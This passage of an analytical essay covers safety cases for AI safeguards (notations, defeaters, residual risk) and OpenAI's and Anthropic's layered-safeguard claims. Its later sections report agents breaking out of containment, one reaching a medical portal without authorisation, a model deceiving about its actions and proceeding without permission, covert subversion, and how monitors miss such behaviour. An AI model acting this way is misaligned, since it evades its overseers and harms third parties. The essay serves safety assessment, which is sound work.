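Describing confidence in words can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. They recommend calculating confidence mainly to compare arguments, find weak points and decide where more work is worth the effort, and they don't treat the result as decisive.

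In the seven-day example, raising confidence in the detection evidence from 60% to 90% would increase the final product by half, while raising confidence in the revision evidence from 90% to 100% would increase it by only a ninth. Even if the developer doubts the overall figure of 20%, it makes sense to work on detection first, provided that detection is the weaker of the two.

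## How to write the case so that its doubts stay visible

A reader cannot tell from the 20% confidence figure alone that detection is the weak point in the seven-day example. The reader also needs an argument that shows where each doubt lies. Each added safeguard makes that argument longer, so an unsupported assumption becomes easier to overlook.

### One fragment in two notations

Authors usually draw the argument as a diagram in one of two notations. In Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), an argument is the rule that connects evidence or sub-claims to the claim above them. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) calls claims goals and pieces of evidence solutions, and has separate symbols for context and assumptions. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

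Suppose the developer of the assistant tests the filter on 300 harmful requests that refusal training failed to stop, and the filter misses none. The two notations label the parts of the resulting argument as follows:

| Part of the argument | CAE | GSN |
|---|---|---|
| The filter misses at most 1% of the harmful requests that reach it | Claim | Goal |
| Results on test requests show how the filter performs in use | Argument | Strategy |
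| The test requests are no easier to detect than real ones | Side-claim | Assumption, or a goal with its own support |
| The filter missed none of 300 test requests | Sub-claim | Sub-goal |
| The test report | Evidence | Solution |
| The versions of the model and filter, and the definition of "harmful" | Part of the wording of the claim | Context |

In GSN, an author can enter the statement about test requests as an assumption without supporting it. In a simplified diagram from *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, the argument that a system is safe because the developer has dealt with every hazard depends on the assumption that "all hazards are completely and correctly identified". They point out that an argument can be poor even when a diagram makes its structure clear.

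### From a test result to a useful claim

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, separate the measured claim, which states what a test found, from the useful claim people want to draw from it. In the fragment above, the measured claim is that the filter missed none of 300 test requests, and the useful claim is that it misses at most 1% of real ones. Getting from the first to the second requires at least two side-claims, that the tests are independent and that the test requests are no easier than real ones.

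Writing these side-claims down matters more once there is a second safeguard. Suppose the developer adds another filter and tests it on the same 300 requests, again with no misses. Without the side-claims, the two results would seem to support each other. Linking both branches of the argument to the same side-claim about the test requests shows the reader that an error in that claim would undermine both results.

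Experience in aviation suggests that reviewers should spend much of their time on claims like these. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because its software failed to meet its safety requirements. They trace the failures to requirements that overlooked or underestimated some hazard. In the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for instance, the developers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

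### A separate argument about confidence

Hawkins and colleagues found that safety cases often mix claims about how a system reduces risk with reasons to trust the evidence. Almost anything could bear on safety, so the argument grows and its gaps become hard to see. They propose splitting it into a safety argument, which contains only claims about the hazards and how the system controls them, and a separate confidence argument, which explains why a sceptical reader should believe the safety argument.

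The safety argument and the confidence argument connect at assurance claim points, which GSN diagrams mark with small black rectangles. The author places one wherever the safety argument relies on an assertion that sub-claims are sufficient, that a piece of context is appropriate, or that evidence supports a claim. For each point, the author uses the confidence argument to justify the assertion, list what remains unknown, and explain why those gaps (which Hawkins and colleagues call assurance deficits) are tolerable.

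A gap may be tolerable because it is unlikely to conceal a problem, or because the rest of the argument depends little on it. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a word processor might have corrupted the design document for an insulin pump. Nobody has reported such a fault in the word processor, and tests of the finished pump would probably reveal an error in the document anyway.

If a gap is not tolerable, Hawkins and colleagues offer four remedies: change the design, restrict how people use the system, find an independent line of argument, or gather more evidence. Their example of a design change is a hardware backup for software that nobody can test well enough. An added safeguard can therefore make up for doubt about an existing one, but it brings its own claim points. Hawkins and colleagues also recommend checking whether several lines of argument share the same gap.

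They report that early use of the method made arguments shorter and clearer, but their worked example is hypothetical. They accept that a large safety case cannot have a confidence argument for every assertion, and suggest starting with the assertions behind the largest claimed reductions in risk. For the assistant, that might mean examining the filter's test set before the wording of its user policy. A disadvantage of separation is that a busy decision-maker may read the short safety argument and skip the document that contains the doubts.

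### A register of doubts

Assurance 2.0 records doubts in the argument as defeaters. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three types. A rebutting defeater gives a reason a claim may be false, an undermining defeater gives a reason evidence may be unreliable, and an undercutting defeater gives a reason the claim may not follow from the evidence.

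A register for the filter might contain these entries, with invented results:

| Doubt | Type | Status | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter may miss more requests in less common languages | Rebutting | Answered: tests in 20 languages found no such pattern | The claim stands |
| The grader may have marked misses as stopped | Undermining | Upheld: the grader overlooked 4 of 20 planted misses | The developer must grade the tests again or weaken the claim |
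| The test requests may be easier than real ones | Undercutting | Open: there are too few real attempts to compare | The case is unfinished unless someone accepts the doubt |

Answered doubts stay in the case, so later reviewers can see that someone has already considered them. If a doubt is upheld, the developer has to change the system, the evidence or the claim. In the second row, the grader caught 80% of the planted misses. If we treat that rate as exact, the upper limit on the filter's miss rate rises from 1% to about 1.25%. Bloomfield and Rushby require authors to refute every defeater in a finished case or accept it as a residual risk.

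An author can also build the whole argument from doubts, an approach known as eliminative argumentation. The author tries to refute the claim that the filter misses more than 1% of requests, rather than directly support the claim that it misses at most 1%. Some engineers then measure confidence by how many of the identified doubts they have eliminated, which would be one out of three in the register above. But this count is a poor measure of how likely it is that the filter misses at most 1%. If the developer added a safeguard with six easily answered doubts, the count would rise to seven out of nine, although the doubt about the test requests would be as serious as before.

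*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that answering doubts also makes a case longer, because each answer needs its own claims and evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that evaluators write a short "sentencing statement" for the people who will rely on the case, explaining why the system is safe, why readers should have confidence in that, and under what conditions they should use it. Few of these readers will see the open doubts if they appear only in the full case.

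### Someone has to accept what remains

Some doubts will still be open when the company has to decide on release. Barrett and colleagues sort them into four groups, three of which come from Bloomfield and Rushby. For the assistant, they might include:

- **Deductiveness doubt:** the sub-claims may leave out a route to harm.
- **Evidential doubt:** the developer may have tested too few long conversations.
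- **Interior doubt:** a step may be logically valid but unsound where people use the system, for example because it applies a rate measured in English to users who write in other languages.
- **Contextual doubt:** something outside the developer's control may change, such as the tools that misusers can get elsewhere.

Feakins and colleagues describe how other industries handle the risks that remain. A "risk owner" decides whether to accept each risk or spend more on reducing it, and the developer documents what it has done about each one. The paper's example is the risk that a model helps someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The developer can't remove all the relevant material from the training data, so it uses RLHF and then trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. RLHF can also make a model more likely to tell users what they want to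 hear, and the risk owner may choose to accept that risk.

In Britain, risk owners apply the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". They may stop reducing a risk when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Feakins and colleagues suggest that this principle helps with catastrophic risks from AI, where even a negligible probability of unlimited harm seems intolerable. It is hard to see how, because no cost is disproportionate to preventing unlimited harm. The risk owner would still have to set some limit on the harm or its probability.

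Each accepted doubt should be recorded with the name of the person who accepted it, their reason, and a date for reviewing it. The name makes it harder for people to assume that someone else has dealt with the doubt. The decision may still be a bad one, especially if the person who accepts the risk also gains from the release.

### Deploying a safeguard without taking credit for it

A developer can deploy a safeguard but leave it out of the argument, which engineers call taking no credit for it. When nuclear engineers analyse an accident that a plant must withstand, they conventionally take no credit for ordinary control systems that might help. They do assume that those systems operate if that would make the accident worse. Similarly, in layers of protection analysis, chemical engineers count a safeguard towards the calculated risk reduction only if it is effective, auditable, and independent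 of both the other layers and whatever started the accident. Plants still have alarms and procedures that don't meet these criteria, but engineers leave them out of the calculation.

This suits safeguards that probably help, but by an amount nobody can establish. Bloomfield and Rushby say there is little doubt that a diverse backup makes a system more reliable, but it is very difficult to show by how much. They conclude that such a backup "probably increases safety significantly, but not so much confidence in assurance". They expect more from a guard, a simple component that checks the output of a complicated one, because engineers can verify the guard thoroughly. Similarly, a rule that blocks all of the assistant's access to a particular tool may deserve credit in the safety case even if a second AI filter does not.

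In the 1,000-attempt example, the case can succeed without counting the second layer if the limit on harm is 200 successful attempts a year, because the first layer alone gives 99% confidence of meeting that limit. The claim would also hold during an outage of the second layer. If the limit is 50, the first layer alone gives only 1% confidence, and the case fails even though the system would probably meet the limit.

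Between these limits, the developer can claim partial credit. With a limit of 100, the first layer alone gives 50% confidence. If the second layer at least halves the risk, confidence rises to about 99%. This claim needs little test data. Five independent tests without a miss are enough for 95% confidence that a layer misses fewer than half of the requests that reach it. Showing a miss rate below 1% with the same confidence takes about 300. Most of the remaining work is supporting the side-claims that the layer runs on all traffic and that the tests resemble real misuse.

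A developer who leaves a safeguard out of the argument must still claim that the safeguard does not harm the layers the argument relies on. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system, whose failure is a new hazard for the engineers to analyse. Likewise, a monitor left out of the argument can flood responders with false alarms, and a filter left out of it can remove the text that would have led the assistant to refuse.

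The developer must also avoid accidentally taking credit for a safeguard that the case leaves uncredited. In the earlier set of 1,000 harmful requests, refusal training failed on 200, and the filter missed 60 of those. If the developer tests refusal training with the filter switched on, only 60 requests get through, and refusal training appears to miss 6% of requests instead of 20%. The argument then depends on the filter, even though the case doesn't credit it. The developer should therefore measure the credited layers with the uncredited safeguard switched off, then switch it on to check for side effects.

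### When to reopen the case

Because a safety case covers one version of a system in one setting, Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to state how well the case would withstand changes, how the developer would detect them, and how the argument would adapt. For the assistant, the following changes should reopen it:

| Change | What it puts in doubt | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | Every measured miss rate and any inability claim | Repeat the capability and safeguard tests |
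| A new limit on acceptable harm | Whether the existing evidence is strong enough | Compare the risk estimate with the new limit |
| A new cut-off score for the filter | The filter's miss rate and the responders' workload | Measure misses and false alarms again |
| An incident | The threat model, the miss rates or the response times | Find out which claims the incident contradicts |
| A failed assumption | Every branch that relies on it | Withdraw the affected credit until there is new support |

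The last row is easier to follow if the case lists each assumption once and links it to every claim that needs it. If the developer discovers a partner's interface that bypasses both the filter and the monitor, the links show that the case can no longer count either safeguard for that traffic, which the phrase "defence in depth" alone would not show.

Developers can't fully review a safety case after every change. In the misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues, for example, the developer retrains the assistant and its filters every day. A case for such a system could define in advance which routine updates it covers and require each one to pass a fixed set of tests. The developer would then reopen the case only if an update failed a test or fell outside that definition.

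A developer can also decide before release how many successful attempts would reopen the case, which makes it harder to explain them away later as bad luck. Suppose the case claims at most 20 successful attempts a year. If the true rate is 20, five or more in one month would happen by chance less than 3% of the time, so five confirmed successes in a month could reopen the case. Since the developer won't detect every success, the trigger should probably be lower.

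Barrett and colleagues suggest monitoring the system after release to manage doubt about the environment it operates in. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* proposes separating the argument about operation from the argument about design and marking the links between them. Staff could then trace a late alert or a missing log to the design claim it affects without reading the whole case.

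### Paperwork and confirmation bias

Critics doubt any of these techniques will work if the people writing the case have already decided that the system is safe. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that someone who tries to show a system is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She thought engineers should instead look for ways the system could be unsafe.

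Supporters of safety cases largely accept the point. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, agree that people who judge a case are prone to confirmation bias, and offer defeaters as part of the remedy. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, proposes a method in which authors look for ways the system may not be safe. He thinks a better process will help more than new notations or tools.

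Assurance 2.0 also asks how well evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite. One measure, which comes from the statistician I. J. Good, is:

weight of evidence = log [P(evidence | claim is true) / P(evidence | claim is false)]

Suppose a filter misses either 0.1% of harmful requests, as the developer claims, or 2%. Ten tests without a miss are 99% likely if the claim is true and 82% likely if it is false, so they barely help to distinguish the two. For 300 tests without a miss, the probabilities are 74% and 0.2%, so that result is about 320 times as likely if the claim is true. A biased author might cite either result because both agree with the claim, but only the second is strong evidence for it.

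None of this helps if the people writing the case overlook important doubts or list only the ones they can answer. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest both involving independent people with different opinions and writing counter-cases, which argue that the system is not safe. A developer could pay an outside team to write a counter-case, much as it pays red-teamers for successful attacks.

In his official review of the Nimrod crash, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the case as paperwork. They presented the work as complete while many hazards were still open or unclassified. A register of doubts with a named owner for each directly addresses that last failure, though a company could fill in the register just as carelessly.

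Feakins and colleagues fear that frontier AI developers could fall into the same "paper safety" if they write the case only after finishing a model. By then, a developer can add a filter but can no longer easily change the training data or the model's design. Their example in GSN covers development, deployment and the period after release. It addresses only two hazards, weapons capabilities and a model that pretends to share its developers' aims, so it illustrates a structure but could not support its top claim of no catastrophic impact.

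Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development, so his criticism applies to how AI developers have used the method. This is a fair defence of the method, but a company still has an incentive to reach the conclusion that lets it release the model.

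### Putting safeguards in a wider argument

In the BIG argument, Habli and colleagues structure a safety case to start above the model, with whether a system fairly distributes its benefits, its remaining risks and its limits on people's autonomy. The next level covers the safety of the whole system, including backups, monitoring and human oversight. Below that are arguments about individual models, which for general-purpose models include their guardrails.

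This arrangement makes it easier to see how safeguards and models depend on one another. For example, a monitor that limits sudden changes in a drone's direction can reduce how much developers have to prove about the AI that steers it. Habli and colleagues caution that such monitors can be hard to assess when nobody knows the right answer at the time, as with a system that identifies objects in images. An AI filter has the same problem when it judges whether an ambiguous request is harmful.

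The structure can also account for harm caused by an overly sensitive safeguard. Habli and colleagues give the example of a satellite that uses AI to detect wildfires. They treat missed fires and false alerts as separate hazards, because a false alert can send firefighters away from a real fire. The system must detect 95% of the active fires that its instrument picks up, and it must raise no more false alerts than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. The assistant's developer could set similar limits on how many harmless requests the filter blocks and how many false alarms reach responders. A stricter filter that exceeded either limit would fail the safety case, even if it let fewer harmful requests through.

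## What AI developers claim for their layered safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish arguments about their models' safety, and both rely on several layers of safeguards. Much of this material concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, so the harmful attempts come from the model itself. Better training can then reduce N, the number of attempts in the residual-risk formula, while the other layers determine how many succeed.

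### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In its September post on what a safety case for training should contain, OpenAI doubts that these cases can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that nobody designed. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, lists three technical layers that a case should cover: alignment training, containment (keeping the model inside a restricted computing environment) and live monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to models in use inside or outside the company.

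| Layer | Evidence or work the guidelines call for | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Reviews of training data and graders, and checks on whether the model recognises tests | The model may behave differently outside the tests |
| Containment | Repeated red-team attempts to break out, with repairs to any gaps | A later model may find a gap that the red team could not |
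| Monitoring | A high detection rate for known kinds of misbehaviour | The rate may be much lower for kinds that nobody has thought of |

Neither 卜 nor The Indian Express mentions a miss rate for any layer, or a joint miss rate for all three. But the guidelines would make a joint rate easier to measure, because they ask developers to keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. Auditors could use these records to find which layers missed the same action.

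Monitoring deserves more credit under a rule that automatically pauses the training run if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. An unread alert would then lead to a pause instead of counting as a miss. The rule doesn't help if someone reads the alert and wrongly dismisses it, or if the monitor never raises one.

The guidelines also add checks on the argument itself. A second person looks for flaws in the safety case, assesses the risk separately and writes a "dissent report", to which the training team has to respond. The report is close to the counter-case that Bloomfield and Rushby suggest, except that an employee writes it. The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, the company must be ready to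 pause all the training it covers.

Any of the three vetoes can stop a bad safety case, but everyone with a veto reads the same document and works for the company that wants the run to go ahead. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi says he would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the decision does not rest with one level of management. He welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also worries about their "enumeration pattern", presumably because a developer can address every risk on a list and still miss others.

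He would also count any attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, even if a safeguard prevents it, which would give developers much better data. Suppose containment stops 99 attempts in 100. After 100 attempts, a developer who counts only breakouts has about one event from which to estimate how often the model misbehaves. Counting every attempt gives 100 events and, by the 1/√k rule, reduces the log standard deviation of the estimate from about 1.0 to 0.1. However, developers can count only the attempts they detect.

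### Different layers at different stages

In its post of 18 November, OpenAI names four layers: alignment, sandboxing (its term for containment), safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. OpenAI says that several layers will "reduce dependence on any single safeguard". This is a weaker claim than saying the layers fail independently, because almost any second layer reduces dependence on the first, even one that usually fails on the same cases.

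OpenAI also relies on the four layers to different degrees at different stages. During training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. Once employees start using the model, the model can reach more of the internet and the company's own code and messages. OpenAI then depends more on alignment, controls on the wider system and live monitoring, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A safety case that gave all four layers full credit throughout would overstate the protection at each stage.

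The scope of OpenAI's documents varies too. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under European and Californian law, applies to models that people outside the company can use. It covers internal use in only some cases, for the risk that a model gets around oversight. To learn which safeguards apply from training to release, a reader therefore has to combine several documents and check that evidence from one stage still holds at the next.

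OpenAI says it evaluates at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. It is right to evaluate the protections together, because a joint miss rate describes the combination. In testing, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents they should not be able to reach. This kind of test could measure two layers at once if OpenAI also recorded whether the monitor noticed each breakout.

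Suppose the models make 200 independent attempts to break out, ten succeed, and the monitor misses three of the ten. Both safeguards then fail in 1.5% of attempts, with an exact 95% interval from 0.3% to 4.3%. The monitor misses 30% of breakouts, but the interval for that rate runs from 7% to 65%. Better containment would leave even fewer breakouts on which to test the monitor. The test may also be biased, because a model instructed to break out has no obvious reason to hide its intentions, while a misaligned model might have one.

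### Models that guard models

In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it expected models to "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". It said this would let monitoring, alignment and security measures scale with model capability. That is an advantage, since people could not read everything that thousands of agents do. But if related models help to test alignment, attack the sandbox and watch for misbehaviour, a blind spot they share could be a common cause of failure for all three layers. Yang found a similar overlap among AI judges, including judges from different companies.

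Some of OpenAI's safeguards need not depend on a model's judgement. For example, OpenAI cuts its research computers off from the internet. Such a barrier can still have gaps, but they are less likely to be the same as a monitor's. A safety case could show this difference by recording which models helped to build, run and test each layer.

OpenAI's decision in September to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that it does not treat its layers of safeguards as interchangeable. The model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report recounted by thezvi. It was more deceptive about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI could have argued that monitoring and blocking would make up for weaker alignment, but it cancelled the release. The decision may have had as much to do with quality as with safety, since Sam Altman,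 OpenAI's chief executive, described it as normal practice for a model that would not have been good for users.

### When containment did not hold

Before July 2026, OpenAI relied on containment to keep agents away from outside systems during testing, but that containment failed in the Hugging Face incident. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI then tightened containment and expanded its monitoring.

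Monitoring gives OpenAI a second reason to expect that a breakout will not lead to serious harm, but it acts later than containment. On 20 September, an agent in training again reached an outside service. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitor detected this after about 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the run only after about two and a half hours. The incident is evidence that monitoring can detect a breakout quickly, but much weaker evidence that it prevents harm, unless the harm takes hours to develop.

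OpenAI has since built a system that, according to IT之家, can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This limits the delay after the order, but not the time people take to decide to give it. OpenAI also revised its response procedures. In a safety case, OpenAI would have to time the whole sequence from the first sign of trouble to the stop, preferably in unannounced exercises for the staff on duty.

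Mediafax reports that OpenAI also added blocking controls at two independent levels, so that either one alone would prevent the same kind of access. To support this claim, OpenAI would need to test each control with the other switched off. Even if both pass, they could still fail together, for example if both use the same mistaken list of permitted connections.

Developers discover some failures only weeks after they happen. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian medical services portal, but OpenAI did not identify the incident until 11 August, while reviewing its models' activity. A safety case written in July would have left it out. A developer who cites a low number of incidents as evidence that its safeguards work therefore also has to estimate how many it has not yet found.

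### What "very low" means

The main claim of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 is that the model does not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes. This claim excludes cases where people's harmful intentions play a central part. Besides evidence about the model, the report covers monitoring of Claude Code (the company's programming tool) and security measures to protect the model's weights (the numbers that define it). Anthropic concludes that the overall risk is "very low but not negligible".

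Anthropic's description of the risk as "not negligible" is more candid than a claim that there is no risk, but readers cannot compare it with a numerical limit, such as the one in ten million a year in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. It also combines the probability of harm with Anthropic's doubt about its own argument. A reader might take it to mean that a small risk is well established, or that the risk is probably zero but the evidence has gaps.

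Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, made such documents, which it calls Risk Reports, a regular part of the company's safety policy. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, they set out the threats, the evidence, the safeguards and an analysis of the remaining risk. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The policy also introduced a public roadmap of planned safety work. Anthropic says the roadmap's goals are not "hard commitments", so a safety case should not count a safeguard that exists only on the roadmap.

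New models can appear more often than Risk Reports. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, which describe each model and its tests, are dated 24 days apart. In the Opus 5 *System Card* (2026), Anthropic argues partly by comparison with Claude Fable 5. It says that it had already rated Fable 5's alignment risk as very low, that Opus 5 is not more capable overall, and that tests found no new worrying alignment properties.

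This saves work, but the conclusion depends on the earlier rating. If assessors are 90% confident in the rating of Fable 5, and 95% confident that Opus 5 is no riskier if that rating is right, the argument supports only about 86% confidence in the rating of Opus 5. A mistake about Fable 5 would also affect every other model that Anthropic assessed the same way.

The comparison must also account for how people use the models. Suppose a new model misbehaves half as often per task as the old one, but people give it three times as many tasks. If the safeguards catch the same share of misbehaviour, the total risk rises by half, even though the new model does better when tested on its own.

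A rating can also stay the same while the risk grows. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 rates alignment risk as very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". According to thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, the company also rated Opus 5's risk as very low, but higher than that of models released before Claude Mythos Preview. If "very low" meant a chance below one in 1,000 a year, a model at one in 10,000 and a successor at nine in 10,000 would receive the same rating. Small increases also add up. If each of five successive models were 20% riskier than the one before, the fifth would be about 2.5 times as risky as the model that preceded the first, even though each increase might look small. Anthropic deserves credit for stating that the risk rose, but readers also need to know by how much.

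*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a related objection about another model, arguing that some of the card's reassuring conclusions rest on comparisons or tests that Anthropic's own findings put in doubt. It praises the card as thorough and honest about its limits, but argues that "very low" expresses more confidence than the methods support. It accepts that these problems do not show the model to be unsafe.

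### Who checks the argument

Developers can reduce doubt about a safety argument by letting outsiders examine it. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses. The Google DeepMind arrangements quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) are internal. When a model reaches an alert threshold, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve the response plan. Their approval shows who is responsible for the decision, but readers still need to see the argument to judge whether the decision was sound.

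OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November and describes their work as "complementing our safety cases". One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that the arrangement is still weaker than the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

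Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert work by a model against its developer's intentions:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it in internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The second and third of these four reasons for trust depend heavily on the fourth. If monitors cannot detect subversive reasoning, finding none in tests or internal use proves little. Suppose assessors start out 80% confident that a model would not attempt subversion. If monitors would expose 90% of models that did, finding nothing raises that confidence to about 98%. If they would expose only 30%, it rises to about 85%. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. This weakens the monitoring layer and also makes clean results weaker evidence of alignment.
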